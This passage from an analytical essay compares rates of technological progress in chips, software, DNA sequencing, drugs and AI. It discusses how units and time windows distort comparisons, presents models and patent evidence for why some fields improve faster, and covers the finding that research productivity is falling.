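Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text the same, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the text and the method of building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a publicly documented method, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

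The early text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025 developers were collecting text from the whole internet and filtering it with programs trained to select text that would improve a model. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44. Data accounted for two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

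A 44-fold gain over six years is 1.9 times a year, at the bottom of Ho's range. Patel and Han tested small models on fairly easy questions, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also point out that many changes to model design had another purpose, which was to keep training from breaking down as models grew and so make it possible to use more compute.

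Patel and Han's findings conflict somewhat with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who cite research at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. The studies disagree partly because Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figure for model improvements leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Neither study shows a steady stream of large gains from new model designs.

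Both also leave out most of what has changed since 2024. Ho's survey includes another estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10 times on some science and mathematics benchmarks, though these models cost more to run. Ho adds that capabilities had recently kept rising for a year with little growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain this, but better data might, including the practice problems that companies now buy or build for reinforcement learning.

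If gw's account is right, better methods and more compute probably both contributed to the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Estimating the share of each would require figures for training compute, which the leading companies often keep secret.

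## Can rates from different fields be compared?

The table lists the main records for chips, software, biotechnology and AI. The fourth column gives the number of years each measure took to double or, for costs, to halve.

| Field | Measure | Period | Years to double or halve | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2021 | 2.0 | Price, speed and energy use |
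| Chips | Cost of computation, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 | Work that moved to GPUs |
| Chips | AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | Gains from using shorter numbers |
| Software | Speed of mixed-integer solvers | 2001–2020 | 3.5 | Problems the old solvers couldn't finish |
| Software | Stockfish's Elo rating | 2013–2026 | None (50 points a year) | Gains from faster computers |
| DNA sequencing | Cost per genome | 2001–2022 | 1.2 | Assembling and interpreting the genome |
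| DNA synthesis | Price per base of a gene | 2000–2020 | 3 | Delivery time and maximum length |
| Drugs | Approvals per inflation-adjusted research dollar | 1950–2010 | 9 (getting worse) | How much each drug helps patients |
| AI | Training compute of notable models | up to 2024 | 0.5 | How well developers use the compute |
| AI | Compute needed for a given capability | recent years | 0.3 (range 0.2 to 1) | Compute spent on larger models that small ones imitate |
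| AI | METR's time horizon | since 2024 | 0.3 | Work that is hard to score automatically |
| AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | recent trend | None (16.6 points a year) | Differences in what models are good at |
| AI | OpenAI's pretraining loss | since February 2026 | None (falls 0.156 a year) | Reinforcement learning |

Ranking the fields by the fourth column puts AI first and drugs last, but much of that order depends on the units and dates people happened to choose.

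### How the unit changes the rate

Engineers can describe the same chip by the length of its transistors or by the number that fit into a given area. A transistor half as long and half as wide takes up a quarter of the area, so density rises with the inverse square of length. If density doubles every two years, length halves every four years. The same chips therefore improve at a continuously compounded rate of 35% a year when measured by density and 17% when measured by length.

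The same thing happens whenever one measure is a power of another. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, write performance Q as a power of some design dimension s:

Q = s^A

Taking logarithms gives ln Q = A × ln s, so Q's growth rate is A times that of s. When Q is density and s is length, A is −2.

Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the air in each one affects its neighbours. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the blocks in the leading European model shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, halving in width every eight years. Halving the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times (2³) as much computation, so the computation required for this improvement doubled every 2.7 years.

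Exponents that come from geometry are usually small, such as 2 or 3. A twofold gap between two fields' rates could therefore come entirely from the choice of units, but a twentyfold gap almost certainly doesn't.

### Scores without a natural zero

Costs and operation counts have a natural zero, so "half as much" means the same in dollars as in yen. Elo ratings have no such zero. Predicted results depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the predictions unchanged but make any given gain a smaller percentage.

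The ECI has the same limitation. Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The rise from GPT-5 to the record of 174 looks like a 16% gain. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 and kept points the same size, the same rise would look like a 48% gain. Epoch therefore calls the absolute slope of the index meaningless, though it considers a change in the slope informative.

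Pretraining loss has a zero point, but no model can reach it, and nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go. The loss of OpenAI's models fell 16%, from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a 2026 model. If the lowest possible loss were 0.5 (a made-up figure), the part above that minimum would have fallen 37%.

Comparing accelerations only partly gets around the missing zero. The ECI sped up about twofold in 2024 and OpenAI's loss about sevenfold in 2026. Moving the zero or changing the size of a point doesn't affect those ratios. But if equal steps on a scale stand for unequal gains in ability, as may well be true of loss, the ratios don't accurately measure how much progress in ability sped up. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss was therefore not necessarily larger than the ECI's.

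### Exponential inputs and linear outputs

Progress in a field can look fast or slow depending on whether people measure its inputs or its outputs. In a 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the ratings rose in an almost straight line.

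Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in five fields. In weather forecasting they compared the US weather agency's computing power with its average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead. The error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fall of about a third of a degree:

error = a − ⅓ × log₁₀(computing power)

where a is a constant. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so the error falls in a straight line. The agency's computing power grew by 48% a year (compounded), or tenfold about every six years. At that pace the forecast improves by one degree every 18 years.

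The straight line can't continue forever, because nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the error to zero. And if computers stopped getting cheaper, each further reduction of a third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the one before.

A correlation between two rising trends is weak evidence that one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues rely partly on tests the agency runs before it buys a faster machine. It lets a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Thompson also told MIT News that accuracy jumps when the agency installs a new computer. But forecasters rewrite their programs to use the extra power, so the estimated effect of computing includes the results of that work.

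A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The other two results are less reliable, because the one for protein folding rests on only five systems and the one for oil exploration on a single company, BP. Each tenfold increase in BP's computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that found oil, but the easy sites were running out, which lowered that share by 14 points a year. On those figures, BP would have had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant.

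### Which scale is closer to what people value?

Changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. Some of Felten's readers argued that steady gains in Elo were really exponential gains in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that this is mathematically possible. He defined ExpElo, an exponential function of the Elo rating. The two systems make identical predictions, but a player's expected share of the points depends on the ratio of the two players' ratings in ExpElo and on the difference between them in Elo. A gain of 120 Elo points doubles a player's ExpElo, so gaining 50 points a year doubles it every 2.4 years.

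Felten still preferred the linear scale. Chess officials chose Elo long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide, which suggests that people see those steps as roughly equal. He also pointed out that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold, but nobody had become ten billion times happier. People value computing power for what they can do with it, and each doubling tends to add less than the last.

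On either scale, Felten expected progress in chess to flatten within a few years because the best programs were approaching perfect play. A program that plays perfectly in half of its games should score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so it can be at most about 200 Elo points behind. Stockfish still gained points steadily until 2026, although matches against an older version don't show how far it is from perfect play.

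The case for the exponential scale is strongest where people buy in bulk. A laboratory with a fixed budget can study twice as many people when the price of a genome halves, whether it falls from $10,000 to $5,000 or from $200 to $100. A patient who needs only one genome saves $5,000 in the first case and $100 in the second, so the patient benefits less from each successive halving.

The same AI progress is a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 16.6 points a year, a 5-point gain takes 3.6 months, which is close to the horizon's recent doubling time. An employer who pays by the hour might value a model with twice the time horizon twice as highly, provided it was reliable enough, but doubling the horizon doesn't make the model twice as intelligent.

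The exponential scale is closer to what buyers care about when something is sold by the unit, such as genomes or computation. The linear scale is usually closer to what people care about in forecasts and medical treatments, because they experience degrees of error and years of life.

### The choice of window

The cost of sequencing a genome halved every five months between July 2007 and July 2011, much faster than Moore's law. The Scientist reported that the cost rose by 12%, to $6,618, between April and October 2012. It then fell to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub, halving about every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law.

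Extending the fast trend would have brought the $1,000 genome by the end of 2012. Khan (2011), in *Thoughts on the $1,000 genome, circa 2007*, more cautiously expected it within four years. NHGRI's figure was still a little under $1,500 at the end of 2015.

Endpoints can also come from different kinds of data. The website HumanProgress suggested that sequencing may have had the fastest price decline in history, at 6.5% a month compared with 2.85% for computing. Its calculation starts with $1 billion for the first genome and ends with a $100 price that a company hoped to reach. The decline is about 4.9% a month if measured from the $50 million that a second genome would have cost in 2003 to the $525 that a genome cost in 2022. Sequencing still got cheaper faster than computing over that period, but by a smaller margin.

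Comparisons between fields often use an assumed rate for computing rather than measured data. The Moore's law line on NHGRI's charts, for example, assumes a doubling every two years. The actual cost of computation on CPUs fell more slowly than that after 2005.

Growth rates measured over short periods are unreliable even when nobody picks the periods to make a point. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) cite research showing that technologies follow random walks around an exponential trend. In a random walk, later years don't tend to cancel out a lucky one, so the effects of chance persist. If chance typically moves a field's annual growth by 20 percentage points, a growth rate averaged over four years would typically be off by 10 points, and one averaged over 25 years by 4. Several of the AI rows in the table cover less than four years.

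Progress can also stop for long periods. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looked at 11 data series and found 18 plateaus, many of them lasting decades. The periods of progress, which AI Impacts identified by eye without a statistical test, lasted 20 years on average. A field measured only during such a period will look faster than its long-run average.

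### Changes in quality

Comparisons over time assume that what counts as a genome or a drug approval stays the same. For its older sequencing data, NHGRI required each base to have at most a 1% chance of being wrong. The newer machines had no single accepted measure of accuracy, so the sequencing centres relied on the manufacturers' scores, which they judged to be at least as strict.

Even for one crop in one country, the measured rate of progress depends on the data used. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) estimated how fast the yield per acre of hybrid corn had improved in the United States since the 1980s. The estimates ranged from 1.2% to 2.4% a year, depending on whether they came from patents or field tests, and on which tests were used. At those rates, yield would take between 29 and 58 years to double.

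### Looking beyond the famous cases

Moore's law and the sequencing curve are well known because they are so steep. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, calls the sequencing curve iconic, and Wetterstrand maintains the data behind it. Comparing only such cases would make rapid progress seem normal.

The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database, which collects cost records for 66 technologies, is one attempt at a broader sample. METR plots some of these records in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and notes that each series has its own unit, so only the slopes can be compared, not the levels. The series end in 2013, before the recent advances in AI.

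Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, told MIT News that he began collecting records because many technologies "weren't going as fast as Moore's Law". *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) covers 28 fields, or domains, using 71 measures of performance. Barry and colleagues list the resulting growth rates.

| Growth rate per year | Number of domains | Examples |
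|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 9 | Electric motors, batteries, solar panels |
| 10–20% | 6 | Aircraft, fuel cells, cameras |
| 20–30% | 3 | Genome sequencing, optical storage |
| 30–40% | 6 | Processors, LEDs, CT scanners |
| Over 40% | 4 | Memory chips, MRI, wireless and optical transmission |

The median domain improved by about 15% a year, doubling every four and a half years. The slowest, electric motors, improved by 3.1% a year and doubled every 22 years. The fastest, sending information through optical fibre, improved by 65.1% a year and doubled about every 13 months. Processors were also fast, at 36.3% a year, but six domains improved faster.

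Genome sequencing, at 29.3%, ranks behind processors in this list, but NHGRI's figures for 2001–2022 imply a rate of 58%, which would put it well ahead. The order of the two fields therefore isn't settled. The two sequencing rates probably differ because they cover different periods and use different measures.

The sample also has large gaps. Singh and colleagues note that fields with measured rates cover less than 15% of US patents, and that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured rates for software or clinical medicine. There is no row for drugs. Measuring a rate also requires performance data covering many years, so a technology that failed early is unlikely to appear. Singh and colleagues used patents to predict rates for 1,757 domains, but predictions based on the measured fields can't show whether those fields were typical.

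### Which comparisons hold up

The safest comparisons are between two periods of the same series. Regardless of the units used, the cost of computation on CPUs fell more slowly after 2005 than before, and progress in sequencing slowed after 2011.

Two fields can be compared if both records measure the cost of a fixed task over roughly the same years, and if the gap is too large for units or dates to explain. Optical transmission improved 21 times as fast as electric motors. Squaring or cubing a measure only doubles or triples its rate of improvement, which is too little to close that gap. It is also fairly certain that the cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of writing it, because both records are in dollars and cover about the same two decades.

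AI training efficiency also belongs in this group, because it measures the operations needed to reach a fixed score. Patel and Han's small-scale estimate, one of the lowest, is 1.9 times a year. That is a growth rate of 63%, close to the fastest of Magee's 28 domains. The ECI and Elo have no percentage growth rate, so they can't be included.

The best-known comparison, between Moore's law and Eroom's law, fails for another reason. Moore's law tracks how good the product is, while Eroom's law tracks how many new products a research dollar yields. Bloom and colleagues' productivity figures allow a closer comparison. They found that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years, which is similar to the nine-year halving of drug approvals per research dollar. The comparison is still rough, because Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages while Eroom's law adjusts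 it only for inflation, and a doubling of transistors isn't equivalent to a new drug.

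## Do some technologies improve faster because of how they are built?

Optical transmission improved 21 times as fast as electric motors, a gap that differences in units and dates can't explain. One possible explanation is that some technologies are easier to improve. It may matter how much their parts depend on each other, whether they work better when smaller, and how long it takes to test a change. If such features determine the rate of improvement, a slow field could stay slow however much money it received.

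### A model of linked parts

Changing one part of a machine often forces changes in others. For example, a more powerful car engine may need a stronger gearbox and a bigger radiator, which can cost more than the new engine saves. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

They treat a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. A change to one part affects d parts in total, including itself, so d is 1 for a part that affects nothing else. Engineers then improve the design by trial and error:

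1. They pick a part at random.
2. They identify all the parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Each of those parts gets a new cost, drawn at random.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the engineers keep the change. If not, they go back to the old design.

Suppose every part now costs $10, and a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100. If the part affects nothing else, a new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If it affects one other part, both get new costs, which must total less than $20 for the change to save money. The possible pairs of costs form a 100-by-100 square. The pairs that total less than $20 fill a triangle in one corner, with an area of 200 out of 10,000, so the chance of success is 2%.

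In general, the chance is S^d / d!, where S is the current cost of the affected parts as a fraction of $100, and d! is 1 × 2 × … × d.

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Chance of success when parts cost $10 | Chance of success when parts cost $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 1 in 15,000 |

Links between parts make success less likely at the start, and they also make the chance of success fall faster as the technology gets cheaper. Halving all the costs reduces that chance to a half of what it was when d is 1 and to a sixteenth when d is 4.

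Over many attempts, the total cost follows a simple rule:

cost ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

Here m is the number of attempts so far, and γ (gamma) measures how rare cheap versions of a single part are. In the example, γ is 1. To halve the cost, engineers have to multiply their total attempts by 2^(γd). When γ is 1, ten halvings take about a thousand times as many attempts if each change affects one part, and about a billion times as many if it affects three.

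This pattern resembles the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure in studies of manufacturing. If the number of attempts grows exponentially, the cost falls exponentially too, at the growth rate of attempts divided by γd. Tripling d therefore cuts the rate of progress to a third. If attempts are a fair measure of research effort, γd is also the β that Bloom and colleagues use to measure how steeply the required effort rises.

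In real designs, some parts are linked to many others and some to only a few. A part can get cheaper when engineers change it or any part that affects it, so its progress depends mostly on whichever of these changes is easiest. Parts for which none of these changes is easy improve slowest and eventually make up most of the cost. If there is only one such part, the total cost may barely move for a long time and then drop sharply. Progress is steadier when several parts are equally slow to improve.

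The model leaves out a lot of what engineers do. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who understands the technology should do better than random search, and that many improvements come from changing the links between parts. They also had no independent way to measure γ, so they couldn't tell whether a technology improves slowly because it has many links or because its parts are hard to improve.

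### Why chips have fewer links than engines

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, use the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation that chips process information at very low power, so their designers can make each component draw almost no current from the one before it. Changing one component then hardly disturbs the other.

Engines and motors have to pass on as much power as possible, which requires closely matched parts. High power also produces side effects such as waste heat, which engineers spend much of their time controlling. To save weight and space, engineers often make one part do several jobs, so any change to that part affects all of those jobs.

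Software can have even fewer links between its parts than chips do. Programmers can divide a large program into modules that exchange information only in agreed ways, so one programmer can rewrite a module without changing the rest. If they organise the program badly, its parts can depend on each other as much as those of any engine.

### Testing the idea with patents

The most direct test would be to map the links between parts in many technologies and compare them with rates of improvement. Making such maps requires long interviews with engineers, and Basnet and Magee found only one map for a technology with a known rate of improvement. So they searched the text of patents for signs of conflict between parts.

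They first read 60 patents from five fields and listed 30 words that inventors used when describing such conflicts. After checking these on 430 more patents, and then on a wider range of fields, they kept six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They dropped "problem" because inventors often used it for something they simply wanted to do better. They then counted the six words in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 fields. Aircraft and power transmission had the highest counts per 100,000 words, and CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest.

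Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of +0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count. If there were no relationship, a correlation this strong would appear about twice in a thousand times (p = 0.002). The correlation stayed positive, between 0.41 and 0.81, in 20 random selections of 14 fields.

The word count accounts for about 31% of the variation (the square of the correlation). The rest must come from other causes or from measurement error. The six words are also a crude way to count links. Inventors in an old, slow-moving field may have more failures of earlier devices to complain about, so slow progress could cause the high count. Genome sequencing isn't among the 27 fields because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count was meaningless.

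The model of linked parts is not yet a practical forecasting tool. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, a recent study of solar power, lists modelling the interactions between parts as work that forecasters would still have to do.

### Gains from making things smaller

Shrinking a transistor makes it cheaper, faster and more efficient, and few other technologies gain so much from a change in size. Basnet and Magee (2016) estimate that the computing a chip can do per unit of volume is proportional to the inverse cube of the size of its features, so making the features 10% smaller raises it by 37%.

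Engines and furnaces get better as they get bigger, but only slightly. Doubling the capacity of a blast furnace raises its cost by about 60%, so each dollar buys 25% more capacity. A larger combustion engine loses a smaller share of its heat through its surface, but this benefit shrinks as the engine grows, and few people want a very large car engine.

Basnet and Magee combine size and links in one formula:

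rate of improvement = K × A / d

K is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that every field can draw on, A is how strongly performance responds to size, and d is the number of parts that each change affects. They suggest that A is three to four times as large for chips as for engines, and that d plausibly ranges from 1 to 6. Together, these differences could make some fields improve 18 to 24 times as fast as others, which is close to the range Magee found across 28 fields. But the upper limit of 6 is a guess, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

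Other technologies have become cheap without shrinking. Solar panels, for example, have to cover a large area to catch sunlight. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the falling cost of silicon panels largely to bigger factories, automation and less waste. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Roberts interviews Malhotra and Schmidt, who argue that some clean energy technologies progress faster than others because of how complex their designs are and how much they have to be customised for each customer. A factory can keep refining a standard panel, but the builders of a one-off plant have to solve some of its problems from scratch.

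Progress also depends on how much room for improvement is left. A large electric motor already turns more than 90% of its electricity into motion, so its efficiency can't rise much further, even if its weight and price can still fall. Similarly, nearly two-thirds of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied may already be in the best possible complexity class.

### Can patents predict how fast a field will improve?

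*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared ten patent measures with the rates of improvement in 28 fields. The best predictor was how often other patents cited a field's patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of 0.76. Together with the patents' average publication year, this measure accounted for 64% of the variation in rates. Benson and Magee estimate that even a perfect theory would account for only 80–84%, because the rates are uncertain.

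Early citations may predict improvement well without causing it. They may reflect how fast a field is already moving, since inventors in a fast-moving field build on recent work. They could also reflect investment, because companies that spend heavily file more patents soon afterward, and these cite the earlier ones.

The correlation between the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of effort, and the field's rate of improvement was only 0.33 and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085). Benson and Magee compare science and invention to a rising sea equally available to every field. On this view, how much a field can use depends more on its own characteristics than on its own research effort.

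But the evidence against effort is weak. The measured correlation is 0.33, but with only 28 fields the true one could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so effort could matter as much as the links between parts. Patents are also a poor measure of effort, since a drug company may spend far more on research per patent than a hand-tool maker. Benson and Magee accept that their measure may be at fault.

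Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the approach to 1,757 fields. They treated patent citations as a network and calculated how often each patent lies on a path connecting others. They then used these scores to predict each field's improvement rate, with a formula fitted to 30 fields whose rates were known. The average predicted rate was 19% a year, and more than 60% of fields were below 12.5%. The predicted rate was 43% for semiconductor devices and 7% for pharmaceuticals.

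The 20 fastest fields all involved software. The fastest, network management, had a predicted improvement rate of 229% a year, or a doubling in less than four months. Singh and colleagues suggest that modular design, which limits the links between parts, helps explain this. However, the slowest fields included candles, handles, clothes hangers and hammocks, which have hardly any parts to link, so having few links isn't enough for fast progress. A hanger may have little room for improvement, or few people may care enough to improve it.

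The number of patents explained only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates, which Singh and colleagues take as evidence that effort within a field matters little. But they had already adjusted each patent's score for its year and patent class, which removes much of any effect of field size. The result also concerns predicted rates, which can be far from the measured ones. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists both kinds of rate, using a close variant of the same method.

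| Field | Measured growth rate per year | Rate predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical transmission | 65% | 38% |
| Processors | 36% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |
| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Aircraft | 12% | 6% |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Several of these predictions are off by a factor of two to four, even though the formula was fitted to the same 30 fields. The sequencing data also end in 2004, before the new machines arrived. NHGRI's longer record gives a rate nearly five times the prediction.

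### Quick trials and slow ones

The model of linked parts counts attempts, but an attempt takes much longer in some fields than in others. In ten years, a team that runs one test a day and builds on each result completes about 3,650 rounds, while a team whose tests take two years completes five. Running many tests in parallel makes up for this only when the tests don't depend on each other's results.

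Programmers can often test a change within minutes, while a clinical trial takes years. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a software company may wait months to find out whether customers like a working product, and a biologist can learn some things in an afternoon. Whole projects still take much longer in biology, partly because of delays outside the laboratory. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

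Medical researchers also work on a system that nobody designed. Chip designers can separate components that interfere with each other, but a drug has to work in a body whose parts evolved together, and a protein that contributes to a disease may also do something essential elsewhere. In the model's terms, medical researchers face many links that they can't remove. They also can't experiment freely, because patients have to consent and regulators require evidence of safety before a trial can grow.

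### What would limit a very intelligent researcher?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, made a similar list when he considered how much very capable AI could speed up science. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
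- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people.
- **Physical laws.** A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

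Amodei thinks the first three are the main limits in biology, with human constraints becoming important in clinical trials. But he expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from a small number of new tools and ideas, about one a year, and that a larger number of talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast.

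As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to an interview with Amodei, distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. Better-designed drugs could raise that share, but they wouldn't speed up recruiting patients or running the trial. AI developers also need detailed human data to train models that design better drugs, and much of that data comes from early trials.

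Marginal Revolution's *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), a blog post that quotes the reply, gives osteoporosis as an example. Researchers have good laboratory models of the disease, but the cost of large trials still discourages companies from developing drugs for it. Better predictive validity, which Scannell and Bosley consider very important, may therefore not be enough on its own.

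Amodei's examples are mostly about discovering tools, while his critics focus on testing treatments. Both could be right, in which case AI would speed up biological research much more than the arrival of new medicines. How soon those medicines arrive would then depend heavily on how far regulators would accept other evidence in place of long trials.

### Where the five fields stand

The table gives a rough judgement of each field on four of these causes.

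| Field | Links between parts | Gains from shrinking | Time to test a change | Legal limits on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few | Very large | Minutes in simulation, months in a factory | Few |
| Software | Few in modular programs | Only through faster chips | Seconds to days | Few |
| DNA sequencing | Moderate | Large | Days to months | Few |
| Drugs | Many, inside the body | None | Years | Strict |
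| AI | Many, inside the model | Only through faster chips | Minutes for small models, months for the largest | Few |

AI is an awkward case because its developers write the training program, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody plans how those numbers interact. Improvements also interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues found that several together save less compute than their separate gains would suggest.

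On the other hand, developers can test an idea on a small model in minutes or hours and measure the result precisely. But results from small models, like drug results from mice, don't always carry over. Careful filtering of training text, for example, may help large models less than small ones.

Drugs do badly on every cause in the table, so we can't tell from them which one matters most. Compilers are more informative because they are software, people can test them within minutes, and no law slows their development, yet the speed of the programs they produce has taken decades to double. Quick trials evidently don't help much when most of the possible gains have already been made.

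DNA sequencing shows that a field can start improving faster when its methods change. DNA itself stayed the same, but sequencing costs fell much faster once laboratories switched from Sanger's method to machines on which engineers could keep packing fragments closer together. Those gains depended on a new way of reading DNA, which someone first had to invent and pay for.

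## How much more research does each further gain take?

Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Bloom and colleagues looked for the same pattern in crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy, and found it almost everywhere.

They were testing the assumption, behind most recent economic models of growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever. If that were true, a government that permanently paid for more researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

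### Counting chip researchers

For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment around the world. They divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to correct for rising wages.

The wage figures may exaggerate the rise in research effort. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented, so graduate pay may have risen more slowly than pay for a given level of talent. But dividing by GDP per person instead of graduate pay gave similar results.

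Which research is counted matters more. About 75% of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% did by 2010, so a large share of its later spending probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting for this.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
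| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| All spending by specialist chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The two largest figures are poor guides to the industry as a whole. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the research in the sample, so its 347-fold rise in research effort largely reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. Industry-wide effort plausibly rose between 8-fold and 26-fold.

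### Crops, medicine, companies and the US economy

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. For corn, research productivity fell 52-fold, more than research effort rose, because yield growth also slowed.

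Research productivity falls less if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. On that measure, it fell 12-fold for corn but rose 1.3% a year for cotton, the one clear exception among the crops.

Medicine needed a different measure because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen in a fairly straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore counted the years of life saved when a disease becomes less deadly:

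years saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each person it kills loses 10 years of life, and its death rate falls by 4%. The gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. The actual figure for all cancers peaked at slightly above 100 around 1990 and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s.

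Data on research spending for each disease are scarce, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of scientific publications as a measure of effort. For each published clinical trial on cancer, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder. Publications are also a rough measure of effort, since researchers may now publish more papers for the same amount of work.

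Bloom and colleagues measured progress in drug research by counting new approvals. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, ending 5-fold lower in 2014 than in 1970.

Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded companies, using sales growth as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 companies with three decades of data, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9-fold. Fewer than 5% of the companies had roughly constant research productivity. This is weaker evidence than the crop and chip data, because successful young companies often grow quickly and then slow down for reasons unrelated to research. The researchers later checked the result with census data on US manufacturers. When they counted scientists directly instead of dividing research spending by wages, research productivity still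 fell 6% a year.

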